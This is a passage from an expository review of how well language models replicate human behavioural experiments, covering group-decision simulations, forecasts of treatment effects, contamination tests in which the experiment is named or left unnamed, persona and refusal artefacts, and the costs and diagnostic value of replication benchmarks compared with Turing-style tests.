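A model that reproduces individuals' answers might still fail to reproduce group decisions. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, using three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. The first is a version of the disease problem. In the second, participants judge whether a damaging military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varies. In the third, they judge a proposal whose apparent author varies. In the human study, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups discussed the problem as equals, and in another 365 groups a leader decided after hearing from advisers.

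In the simulation, a separate GPT-4o agent represented each group member, with a description drawn from the original survey. In each round, all members saw the same chat history and either wrote a message or passed. After the discussion, each recorded a private decision. The group's decision was the leader's choice in advisory groups and the median answer in groups of equals.

For people deciding alone, the simulated results supported the same conclusion as the human data on all three tasks. In groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons, and in four of those the results also agreed on whether the effect was significant. Loss wording made both human and simulated participants gamble more in all three settings. The simulation reproduced disagreement within groups less closely. Simulated members disagreed slightly more than people did on the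 disease problem and less on the other two tasks.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether adding simulated answers to a small human sample improves its estimates. With a quarter of the human data from the individual experiments, the average error was about 0.086 using human data alone and 0.085 with simulated answers added. When the human sample over-represented some groups, adding simulated answers reduced the error in 41 per cent of trials but increased it on average. They recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, which requires only that the simulated effects usually go in the right direction.

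### Answering as a participant and forecasting the result

In all these studies the model supplies individual responses, and researchers calculate the effect from them. A model can also read a description of the whole experiment and forecast the result directly. An accurate forecast shows that the model knows how people behave, but a replication test measures whether it behaves that way itself. For example, a model might correctly forecast that people's preferences reverse in the disease problem and still choose the sure option both times when it takes part.

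The words "simulate" and "predict" do not reliably distinguish the two methods. Zhu and colleagues put "predict" in their title, but their agents acted as participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues used simulated responses to make predictions. Their results are evidence that simulated responses carry information about human effects, even when the effect sizes are wrong.

Direct forecasts have quickly become accurate. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts.

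In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested much newer models in November 2026. She collected economics studies with publicly registered plans and results that came out after the models' training data ended. A typical question was how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to a shop visitor's chance of buying something. The models saw the registered plan but had no internet access.

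OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its squared error was 47 per cent lower than that of a forecast of zero for every effect. The reduction was 25 per cent for the older GPT-5.1 on the same questions and 41 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time for every model except GPT-5.1.

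These forecasts did not greatly exaggerate effects, as simulated participants did. One likely reason is that a forecaster can take into account that most interventions do little, whereas a simulated participant sees only its own condition and cannot adjust the difference between conditions. The studies were also unusually well documented, which may have made them easier to forecast. Only about a tenth of the questions Vivalt started with could be matched to a suitable published result.

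### Why the success rates differ

Models replicated at least 73 per cent of main effects in the study by Cui and colleagues but only about half in the one by Liu and colleagues, partly because the two studies tested different effects. Cui and colleagues used experiments that consist of written scenarios, which suit a program that reads and writes text. A third of the studies in Liu and colleagues' HumanStudy-Bench are games, where the models did worst.

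The studies also measure success differently. Even a faithful repeat of the human studies would fall short of a perfect PAS, so the best score of 0.589 cannot be compared directly with a replication rate of 73 per cent. On framing, Zhu and colleagues counted GPT-4o as a success because loss wording made it gamble more, while Liu and colleagues describe most of their models as missing the human reversal. A model whose choices shift without reversing would therefore meet Zhu and colleagues' criterion but not Liu and colleagues'.

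A simulation can agree with human data at a high rate without reproducing any human effects. Zhu and colleagues checked whether the same kinds of people, such as older or more conservative ones, responded more strongly to each experiment in the human and simulated data. The results agreed in 91 of 108 comparisons, or 84 per cent, but in all 91 neither dataset showed a significant difference. The simulation reproduced none of the six significant differences found in people, and it produced 11 that people did not show.

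Results also differ between models, even when the experiments and the criterion stay the same. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, such as one on how waiting times affect purchases. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 tested, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), replicated three of the nine experiments, while the version with 72 billion replicated seven. Larger models do not always do better, however. On HumanStudy-Bench, GPT OSS 20b had a higher PAS than the larger GPT OSS 120b under three of the four agent designs.

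Prompts account for some of the remaining variation. When the prompts did not describe individual people, GPT-4o produced a significant effect of a proposal's authorship that the human data did not show. Adding the descriptions removed it. Cui and colleagues also adapted the experiments themselves. According to Tsinghua University, the models sometimes misunderstood familiar social concepts or gave identical answers in every run, so the team added explanations and set constraints to imitate a varied population. These changes probably raised the success rate, but they also made the test less like the one people took. Nobody has yet run the same models and prompts on both collections, so no one can say how much of the gap each cause explains.

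It is also unclear how the leading models of December 2026 would answer as participants, even though two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, forecast well. Among the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested, the more capable ones tended to match people more closely on gratitude, though the difference could be due to chance. In Aher and colleagues' older experiment on general knowledge, more capable models matched people less closely because they stopped making human mistakes. More capable models may therefore match people better on tasks where people respond to something that weaker models overlook, and worse on tasks where the human effect is an error.

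## How a successful replication can mislead

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people three lines of clearly different lengths and asked which one matched a reference line. Several others in the room were secretly working with Asch and had already given the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. A language model that also gives the group's answer has replicated the effect. But Asch's experiment is in many textbooks, so the model may have recognised it and produced the behaviour expected of participants, or it may be repeating the published result.

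A model can replicate an experiment because the experiment or its results were in its training data, a problem called contamination. This matters because researchers mostly want to simulate participants in experiments that nobody has run yet. If a model conforms only in Asch's experiment, its conformity doesn't help predict what people would do under pressure in a new setting. A match can also come from a persona that determines the answer, or from a human effect so small that a model could match it by ignoring the experimental manipulation.

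### Naming the experiment

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations with a benchmark called PsyAgentBench. Each experiment runs in four versions, which combine two kinds of prompt with two kinds of content. The prompt either names the experiment, for example by telling the model it is taking part in a replication of Asch's study, or presents the task as routine work without psychological vocabulary. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. In the invented version of Asch's task, the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines. The "group" is a set of scripted answers that the model reads before giving its own.

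The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights that Liu and colleagues also tested. The model had no persona in these runs, and each figure rests on 120 to 160 attempts. The anchoring index is 0 if a suggested number does not affect an estimate and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the suggestion does. Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it.

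| Measure | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: answers that follow the group | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing: fall in the sure option under loss wording | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points | 50 points |
| Sunk cost: rise in the share who continue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 points |
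| Refusals to divide points between groups | 14% | 24% | 19% | 10% | – |

The model never followed the group unless the prompt named the experiment. When it conformed, it often stated the correct line but then gave the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lengths. A tester who ran only the named version with invented content would have found 39.2 per cent conformity, almost the same as in people, and reported an excellent replication. The unnamed versions show that the model had no general tendency to follow a majority on this task.

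These results do not prove that the model recognised Asch's study. The phrase "conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform, even for a reader who has never heard of Asch. Bose proposes mislabelling the task, for example as an anchoring study, to see whether the behaviour follows the name or the task, but has not yet run that test. People seem less sensitive to such information, at least in survey experiments. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test on more than 12,000 participants in which telling them the hypothesis did not change the effects.

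Meta's Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever conformed in any of the four versions until the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. It then followed the group in 46.2 per cent of the textbook trials but in only 3.8 per cent of those with invented content. The model may have been recalling the familiar experiment, which would explain the drop. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made errors on up to 10 per cent of the symbol tasks even without a group, so the invented version was harder for them as well as less familiar.

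### Anchoring, framing and sunk cost

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to anchoring, which depended instead on whether the model knew the answer. On general-knowledge questions, the model gave the fact it had learned and ignored the suggested number. On invented quantities, such as figures for made-up commodities, it more or less repeated the suggestion. People fall between these extremes because they usually have a rough idea of the answer and shift it toward the suggestion. Bose points out that repeating the only number in the prompt may be a sensible use of the available information rather than a bias. Questions that the model can partly answer from its own knowledge would help to settle this, but the benchmark does not yet include any.

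When the prompt did not name the framing experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings. Liu and colleagues found the same in most of their simulations of the disease problem. When the prompt named the experiment, the model chose the sure option in 99.4 per cent of answers under the gain wording and 37.5 per cent under the loss wording. The effect was larger on an invented scenario, which rules out simple recall of the published percentages. But the model may have learned the general rule that gain and loss wordings should produce different choices in a framing experiment, and that rule would apply to new scenarios too.

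Bose found no sunk cost effect in any of the twelve combinations of naming, content and persona. The difference was exactly zero in nine of them and below two percentage points in the other three. However, the scenarios stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. A vaguer description might have left more room for past spending to influence the choice.

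These findings are more useful as a warning than as a description of language models in general. The conformity experiment used three models, but the other four experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. Each textbook or invented condition used a single scenario, so differences between the conditions may come from the particular stories. Bose also ran every experiment at one temperature.

### Profiles instead of a single score

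The anchoring results show how an overall score can mislead. The model's four anchoring figures average 0.49, exactly the human value, although none of the four is near it. If a benchmark reported only the average, the model would appear to match humans perfectly.

Bose had planned to combine direction and size into one replication score but dropped the idea after seeing the results. The five experiments differed too much in kind, and any tolerance wide enough to suit all of them was too wide to separate good matches from bad ones. Bose instead reports a profile of each effect, which gives its direction, its size relative to the effect in people, and how it changes with naming and content. Changing the scoring after seeing the data can let a researcher favour a convenient conclusion, but Bose published the original plan, so readers can see what changed.

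A profile also leads to better predictions. Someone who wants to simulate a committee can see from the profile that gpt-oss-120B is unlikely to follow a mistaken majority in ordinary work, regardless of how it responds to a prompt about Asch. For the same reason, HumanStudy-Bench's results for each hypothesis are more useful than its overall averages. But profiles are hard to rank, and a reader comparing ten models on 45 hypotheses will want some summary, which does little harm if the profile is reported with it.

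### Evidence against simple recall

Liu and colleagues report that some of the best-known effects in their benchmark are among the worst replicated, the opposite of what we would expect if models were only reciting famous results. They also tested contamination directly on two studies, using two kinds of rewrite. One changed the wording but kept every name and number, and the other replaced names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. The test used four models and three runs of each version.

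| Study | Original PAS | Reworded | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The largest loss was 5.2 percentage points, so the models were not relying on exact wording. After the task, Liu and colleagues asked two of the models whether they recognised the study and could name its authors or the type of experiment. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the intentional action study in every run and GPT OSS 120b in only 5 per cent, yet both scored above 0.99. They identified the trust game in 95 and 65 per cent of runs respectively, but scored only 0.293 and 0.353. Identifying an experiment was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing its result.

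This is good evidence against the crudest form of contamination, but it doesn't rule out other forms. A model may have learned the usual answer to a puzzle from thousands of discussions without being able to identify who invented it. The rewrites also kept the structure, quantities and answer options. Bose's invented versions went further by changing the content, and Llama's conformity disappeared when tested on them.

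Liu and colleagues argue that any remaining contamination would raise the models' scores, so the true gap between models and people is at least as large as the measured one. This holds if models reproduce the published result accurately, but contamination can also produce an effect of the wrong size. The argument may not hold if models exaggerate the result, as gpt-oss-120B did when it conformed more than twice as often as Asch's participants.

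The cleanest remedy is to use experiments whose materials and results appeared after the model's training data ended, but few researchers do this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which had compared them on new scenarios. They also describe an alternative for studying a limited family of tasks. The researcher lists every variant in advance, such as every combination of players, budgets and payoffs in a game, and draws some at random for human testing. The researcher then uses part of that sample to choose a prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. The estimate doesn't apply to tasks outside the list, but it is valid for the listed family even if the model has memorised some of the variants, because the ones people answered were selected at random.

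### When the experiment does not transfer

An experiment designed for people can also go wrong with language models when contamination plays no part. Bose identifies three such failures.

*The persona determines the answer.* In an experiment on returning favours, a scripted colleague either does the model a favour or does not, then asks for help that requires a sacrifice. The model always agreed to help when given an agreeable persona, and almost never did when given a persona that was sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing. The favour made no difference with either persona. A tester who used only the agreeable persona and always included the favour might mistake the model's agreement for reciprocity.

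The same sceptical persona reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, which gambled more under the gain wording, and it eliminated conformity in all three models. The persona's description includes the phrase "comfortable disagreeing", which is close to an instruction not to conform. These changes therefore show the effect of one sentence and may have little to do with how disagreeable people behave.

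*Repeated samples of one model stand in for a population.* The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. In Bose's version, each simulated participant states a preference and estimates what percentage of others would agree, and the software compares the estimate with the actual share among the simulated participants. If people divide evenly between two options and each guesses that 60 per cent agree, they overestimate by 10 points. But if 90 of 100 runs of a model choose the same option and estimate that 70 per cent agree, those runs underestimate by 20 points, even though their estimate is higher than people's.

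In every condition, the simulated participants underestimated how many others agreed with them, by between 3.8 and 18.5 points, the reverse of the human effect. The reversal came from comparing their estimates, which were reasonable for real people, with the choices of nearly identical simulated participants. Bose proposes comparing the estimates with the choices of an outside group of real people instead. The original 1977 study avoids part of the problem because it compares the estimates of people who chose one option with those of people who chose the other. But that comparison needs enough simulated participants choosing each option, and a very uniform model may not produce them.

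*Refusals filter the data.* In the group-allocation task, the model divides points between members of its own group and another. People tend to favour their own group even when the groups are formed on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one painter over another. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B refused to answer in 10 to 24 per cent of attempts, presumably because of safety training against unequal treatment. Naming the study raised the refusal rate for groups based on real painters and lowered it for groups with nonsense names. With either persona, the rate never exceeded 5 per cent.

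Conditions are hard to compare when a model refuses more often in some than in others, because the remaining answers are a different selection in each. The model refused most often in the textbook version that named the study. In the remaining answers, it gave its own group an advantage of a little over 20 per cent of the points, compared with about 35 per cent in people. The advantage across all runs would be below 20 per cent if the model had divided the points equally in every run it refused, and above 40 per cent if it had given them all to its own group. The human figure lies within that range, so the data cannot show whether the model is less biased than people.

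Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, and the model wrote curly ones. The software therefore classified the refusals as unreadable answers, which many pipelines discard without anyone looking at them.

### The same answer from a different process

Even an uncontaminated match can come from a process unlike a person's. Block's table of stored replies is the extreme case, but milder ones occur in ordinary tasks. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of these tasks were CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which website visitors select pictures of, say, buses. People and agents did equally well on them but clicked on the pictures in different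 orders.

On 13 tasks in the battery, the agents' scores were not reliably different from people's. For each of these tasks, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish people from agents. They measured its success as the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.55 on average when given only the final score, and 0.88 when given information about how the participant had worked, such as whether they repeated a choice after a win or how much they explored before deciding.

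The method may explain some of this gap. The classifier had one number in the first case and several in the second, and agents used the web pages by reading screenshots and returning commands, which may have affected how they clicked. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in the question. Still, the finding fits Bose's anchoring result, where a plausible average came from two kinds of behaviour that people do not show.

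The process matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it determines what the machine does when the task changes. Rmus and colleagues trained models on three tasks to imitate both people's individual choices and the patterns in them. The average difference from people on those patterns fell to a Cohen's *d* of 0.22, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for leading models without this training. When they tested the trained models on a task left out of the training, the difference rose to 0.66, slightly worse than for models trained on individual choices alone. Much of the resemblance to people was therefore specific to the tasks used in training.

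There is a similar argument about Centaur, a version of Llama trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices very well. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that general-purpose models with simple prompts and access to relevant examples can predict the choices about as well. If several quite different systems fit the data equally well, we cannot tell from a good fit which of them works as people do, or whether any does.

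*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) is less pessimistic. It replies to critics who use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the steps by which it does so. The critics argue that language models may match people in what they compute and still differ in the steps. The paper accepts that relating language models to people takes work, but predicts more convergence between them than the critics do. That prediction is a reason to investigate the steps, and a matching result is a reasonable place to start.

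### Matching averages and realistic answers

Two groups can give the same average answer even when one is divided and the other is unanimous. Missing variation was easy to see in the hyper-accuracy distortion, but it is harder to notice when a published article reports only averages.

Raising the temperature widens the spread of a model's answers but may not make them more human-like. People differ partly in lasting ways, so a generous person will probably be generous again next week. The random differences that temperature adds don't carry over from one run to the next. A tester can tell lasting differences from random ones by asking each simulated participant the same question in two separate runs and checking whether those who gave high answers the first time do so again.

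*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether models that predict individual answers well also estimate treatment effects well. It uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three models received each participant's profile and any message the person had seen. They predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for policies and willingness to do a tedious task in return for planting trees, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

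The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regression models fitted to the human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regression models' error. Across countries, accuracy on answers and accuracy on effects correlated at only 0.10. Some of that weakness must come from noise in the human effects, since each message reached only about 80 people per country, but noise cannot explain why the regression models had half the error against the same human effects.

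Changing a prompt to make the answers more realistic can make estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to each prompt, all three models predicted individual answers better, but their estimates of effects became worse in eight of nine comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8 to 44 points. A different prompt, which told the models to reason from a person's values to their behaviour, improved the estimates of effects in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently improve the predictions of individual answers. A researcher who had no experimental results and chose the prompt that gave more realistic answers would have chosen the one that gave worse estimates of effects.

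Li and Ji suggest that models link attitudes to actions too strongly. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. This can only be part of the explanation, because the prompt that produced the most accurate effects raised the correlation to 0.75. All three models were small and are now old, and every experiment concerned climate change, so the size of the problem may differ for other models and topics.

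### What a match allows a tester to conclude

A match supports a claim only about the quantity compared and the setting tested. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate the experiment in which people read how many Americans want to fight global warming, and a similar experiment. The simulated effects on intentions to speak or act publicly matched the human effects in three of four comparisons, but an effect of zero would have matched in all four.

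The researchers tested whether the model had responded to the message at all by using what they call a response control, which a model can pass only by responding. People who had most underestimated public support ought to raise their estimates most after reading the true figure. The simulated participants did so, and in one experiment the relationship was almost as strong as in people (−0.162 against −0.182). But their beliefs about other people's views moved by only 0.065 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.351 in people. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the tests they had registered in advance. Still, it shows that a model can respond in the right direction but far too weakly, even in an experiment where the simulated effect on intentions looked right.

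They recommend a sequence of checks. The researcher first states the intended use, the quantity to compare and the largest acceptable error. Before running any simulation, the researcher also checks whether an effect of zero would pass and whether the human data are precise enough for any model to pass. After the simulation, the researcher makes the comparison, runs whatever controls the claim requires and reports every planned outcome.

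One of those controls is to check for ceilings. In an experiment on group discussion, an AI facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more of 30 available facts. Simulated groups based on Sonnet already mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76 and could not have matched the human effect. Another control is to check automatic scoring. GPT-4o counted the facts, and its overall counts for five groups simulated with a Mistral model were close to a human coder's. But it erred in opposite directions with and without the facilitator, which shifted the estimated effect by more than one fact.

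Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher can simply replace people with a model in a new study only under certain conditions. The model must not have trained on that kind of scenario, and its errors must not vary with whatever the researcher is studying, such as the experimental condition or people's political party. Showing that the errors don't vary in this way would require the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

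They prefer to combine a small human sample with a large simulated one, using a correction that in its simplest form is:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the large sample)

If the model predicts higher answers for the people in the study than for the wider population, the human sample probably gave higher answers than the population would, and the formula lowers the estimate. A model that always predicts two points too high does not bias the estimate, because the error appears in both terms and cancels. The weight λ depends on how well the model predicts individual answers, and is near zero if it predicts them badly. The gains in precision have been modest so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimate at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions.

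When no human results exist for a question, Li and Ji suggest checking the model against experiments with similar scenarios or running a small human pilot. If neither is possible, a researcher can at least alter the message and see whether the answers change sensibly. When Li and Ji reversed the argument of a persuasive message, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on beliefs generally fell, but its predicted effects on actions followed no consistent pattern. Passing such a check would show that the responses are coherent, but not that they are accurate.

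Some uses of simulated participants do not require them to match human results. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find survey questions that readers could interpret in different ways. Such ambiguity is a fault in the survey even if the simulated participants do not resemble real people.

### Controls for a tester

1. Run the experiment with its name, without it and with a wrong name, using the textbook content and several invented versions.
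2. Include experiments from after the end of the model's training data. Ask whether the model recognises each study, but only after the task, and don't treat a "no" as proof that it never trained on the material.
3. Run the task without a persona as well as with one, and check that the persona does not settle the answer by itself.
4. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately in every condition, and work out how far they could change the result.
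5. Use real people as the reference group whenever a measure depends on what others in the population think or do.
6. Calculate in advance whether a model that ignored the experiment would pass, and add a test that it would fail.
7. Check the spread of answers, the raw difference between conditions and the room left on the scale, as well as the standardised effect.
8. Report each effect separately, and test a related task before relying on the model there.

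## Choosing a test by cost, objectivity and diagnostic value

Liu and colleagues claim three advantages for replication tests over the imitation game. They say the tests are objective, because a fixed statistical procedure replaces a judge's impression; decomposable, because researchers can trace disagreement to particular effects; and scalable, because testing one more machine costs little. Each claim is partly right, and how much it matters depends on what the tester wants to know.

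### What each test costs

A conversational test needs new games for every machine, and many of them if the result is close. Suppose a machine's true win rate is 55 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of telling it from 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers need:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780 games

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. Jones and Bergen's materials list a payment of $13.75 per participant for eight conversations. Each game needs two people, so it costs 2 × $13.75 / 8, or about $3.44.

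| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 50% | Participant pay |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 35 | $120 |
| 60% | 190 | $670 |
| 55% | 780 | $2,700 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $17,000 |

Identifying a very convincing machine is cheap, but comparing two versions of the same machine costs far more because both win rates are uncertain. Detecting an increase in the win rate from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 games with each version and cost nearly $11,000 in total.

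Running all 12 studies in HumanStudy-Bench cost from $0.20 (Mistral Nemo with life stories) to $10.37 (Claude Haiku 4.5 with a role instruction). All 40 combinations of model and agent design cost about $89 in total, enough to pay for 26 conversational games. These models were cheap, but even ten times the cost of the most expensive run is only about $100.

The figures leave out the expert labour of choosing the studies, checking the later evidence and rebuilding each experiment. If that work cost $30,000, an invented but plausible sum, the benchmark would become cheaper than conversational tests at $2,700 each by the twelfth machine. The figures also leave out the cost of new experiments and new human results, which researchers need once models have trained on the old experiments. A replacement of the same size would need 6,588 people, whose pay would come to about $11,300 at the $1.72 that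 Jones and Bergen's materials imply for one conversation.

Replication tests are therefore cheap to run on each extra machine but expensive to extend to each extra question. Conversational tests are expensive to run on each extra machine, but an interrogator can raise a new subject at no extra cost. A laboratory that compares dozens of models on the same effects will save a great deal with a replication benchmark, but someone with one machine and an unusual question may not.

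### A fixed rule and the choices before it

HumanStudy-Bench calculates scores with ordinary code, without a person or model judging whether an answer seems human. Two laboratories with the same simulated answers will get the same scores, whereas human judges often disagree about the same conversation.

But before the code ran, people selected the effects, worded the prompts, set the prior assumptions behind the Bayes factors and decided which human result to use as the standard. Different choices can change the score even if the model stays the same.

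These choices are at least public, so critics can change one and recalculate the score, but they can't do that with an interrogator's private idea of how people talk. Liu and colleagues tried several alternatives to their own statistical assumptions, and under every one, models given demographic details scored higher on average than models given only a role instruction.

A score computed by a fixed rule can also be imprecise. When Liu and colleagues resampled the simulated answers, the standard errors of the overall Probability Alignment Scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.033. The true errors may be larger, because the calculation treats several answers from one simulated participant as independent. Gemini 3 Flash without a description scored 0.542 and GPT-5 Nano with demographic details scored 0.539, a difference too small to show that either is better.

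Repeating a test exactly may be impossible if the model is no longer available. Grok 4.1 Fast went out of service before Liu and colleagues finished, so they used Grok 4.3 for one study. Jones and Bergen had the same problem with GPT-4.5.

A conversational test also has a fixed scoring rule, which is to count the judges' verdicts, but the verdicts themselves are subjective. That is a flaw when testing whether a model gambles as people do, but not when testing whether strangers will mistake it for a person.

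### What a failed hypothesis tells a developer

Suppose a model chooses the sure option under both wordings of the disease problem. Its developer can see that the model differs from the original students mainly under the loss wording, where 78 per cent of them gambled. HumanStudy-Bench keeps the answers behind each score, so the developer can also read what the model wrote. A 45 per cent win rate in a conversational Turing test would not show the developer where to start looking.

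The developer still can't tell why the model failed. The model may have worked out that the two wordings describe the same programmes, learned to avoid any option in which everyone could die, or recognised a well-known trick question. The persona may also have made it cautious. The developer could test these explanations by replacing lives with money, changing the probabilities, or removing the persona, but each change would require a new experiment.

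The right response also depends on the cause and on what the model is for. A model that isn't misled by the wording needs no repair if it will advise patients, but it is a poor stand-in for patients in a study of how they read leaflets. And if the hypothesis is one of the 24 with only related support, the original human result may be the problem.

A diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because a change that improves one effect can worsen another, as life stories did for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who fixes one effect therefore has to rerun the tests for the others, which is practical because each run costs little.

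### A speech test with 18 ratings

Conversational tests can also produce more than a pass or fail result. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply aloud, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded short conversations with each system in a studio. In an online game, 397 people then made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker in a recording was human.

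No system passed. Listeners judged real people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but judged the systems to be human only 7 to 31 per cent of the time. The recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and listeners could not ask questions. The researchers had also removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, discarded many conversations between people that contained interruptions, and evened out the pauses. These steps probably helped the machines, so the gap may have been wider in live conversation.

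To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the conversations on 18 dimensions, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). The systems nearly matched people at remembering what had been said, logical coherence and pronunciation. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and rarely said "um" or made breathing sounds. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much. A developer could conclude that the voice and manner need more work than the content. At the stated rates, the ratings took about 175 hours of paid work, so the diagnosis cost more than collecting verdicts alone.

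The ratings are not fully independent, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed them and changed 29 per cent, by an average of two points. That knowledge may have led the experts to hear a machine's voice as more mechanical. A tester using such ratings for diagnosis should keep reviewers unaware of which speakers are machines.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the human listeners with nine general-purpose AI models, which judged 45 per cent of the recordings correctly on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. Two-thirds of these recordings had a machine as the second speaker, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67 per cent. The chatbot judges that Agarwal describes also did badly.

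A specialised judge did much better. The researchers trained a model to predict the 18 ratings and use them to decide whether the speaker was human. It was right 96 per cent of the time overall, and 93 per cent of the time on kinds of synthetic voice absent from its training. When they trained it on the ratings as they were before the experts changed them, its overall accuracy was 88 per cent. Such a judge could make repeated testing almost as cheap as running a benchmark, and developers could use its predicted ratings to see what to fix. But it was trained on systems from 2025, so they would need new human judgements to check it as voices improve.

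AI systems for video calls are improving quickly. According to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, the American company Tavus tested a new model in one-minute video calls. Of 54 people, 26 (48 per cent) thought they were talking to a real person, compared with 2.4 per cent for the company's previous system. Tavus calls this the first pass in a video Turing test. But 48 per cent would match the rate for real people only if callers also accepted real people as human about half the time, and listeners in the speech test did so far more often.

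### Traits learned from transcripts

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, extracted a diagnosis from Jones and Bergen's text conversations and then used it to train models. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations were at least 50 words long, and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-5 read the two conversations in each game, chose the human and gave three to five reasons. It was right 65 per cent of the time, while the original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games.
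2. A program grouped the 2,735 reasons by meaning, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits, such as keeping replies brief and casual.
3. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait.
4. A statistical model called a logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from machines.

The researchers then kept the 16 traits with the largest weights, positive or negative:

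score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

Here *a* is the rating on a trait, *w* its weight and *b* a constant. The score classified 77 per cent of conversations correctly, almost the same as with all 32 traits. Brevity had the largest weight, at 1.37, and small typing errors had the next largest positive weight, at 0.71. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73 and asking follow-up questions −0.43, even though GPT-5 had given both as signs of a human. The machines in these games may have overdone them. A negative weight also depends on which other traits are in the formula, so it is not a reliable guide for developers.

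The 77 per cent may be too high, because the traits came from the same games. But the score also worked in a study of conversations about cancer care, where a randomly chosen conversation with a human patient had a 91 per cent chance of scoring higher than one with an AI patient. The AI was GPT-3.5, which is much easier to recognise than a current model.

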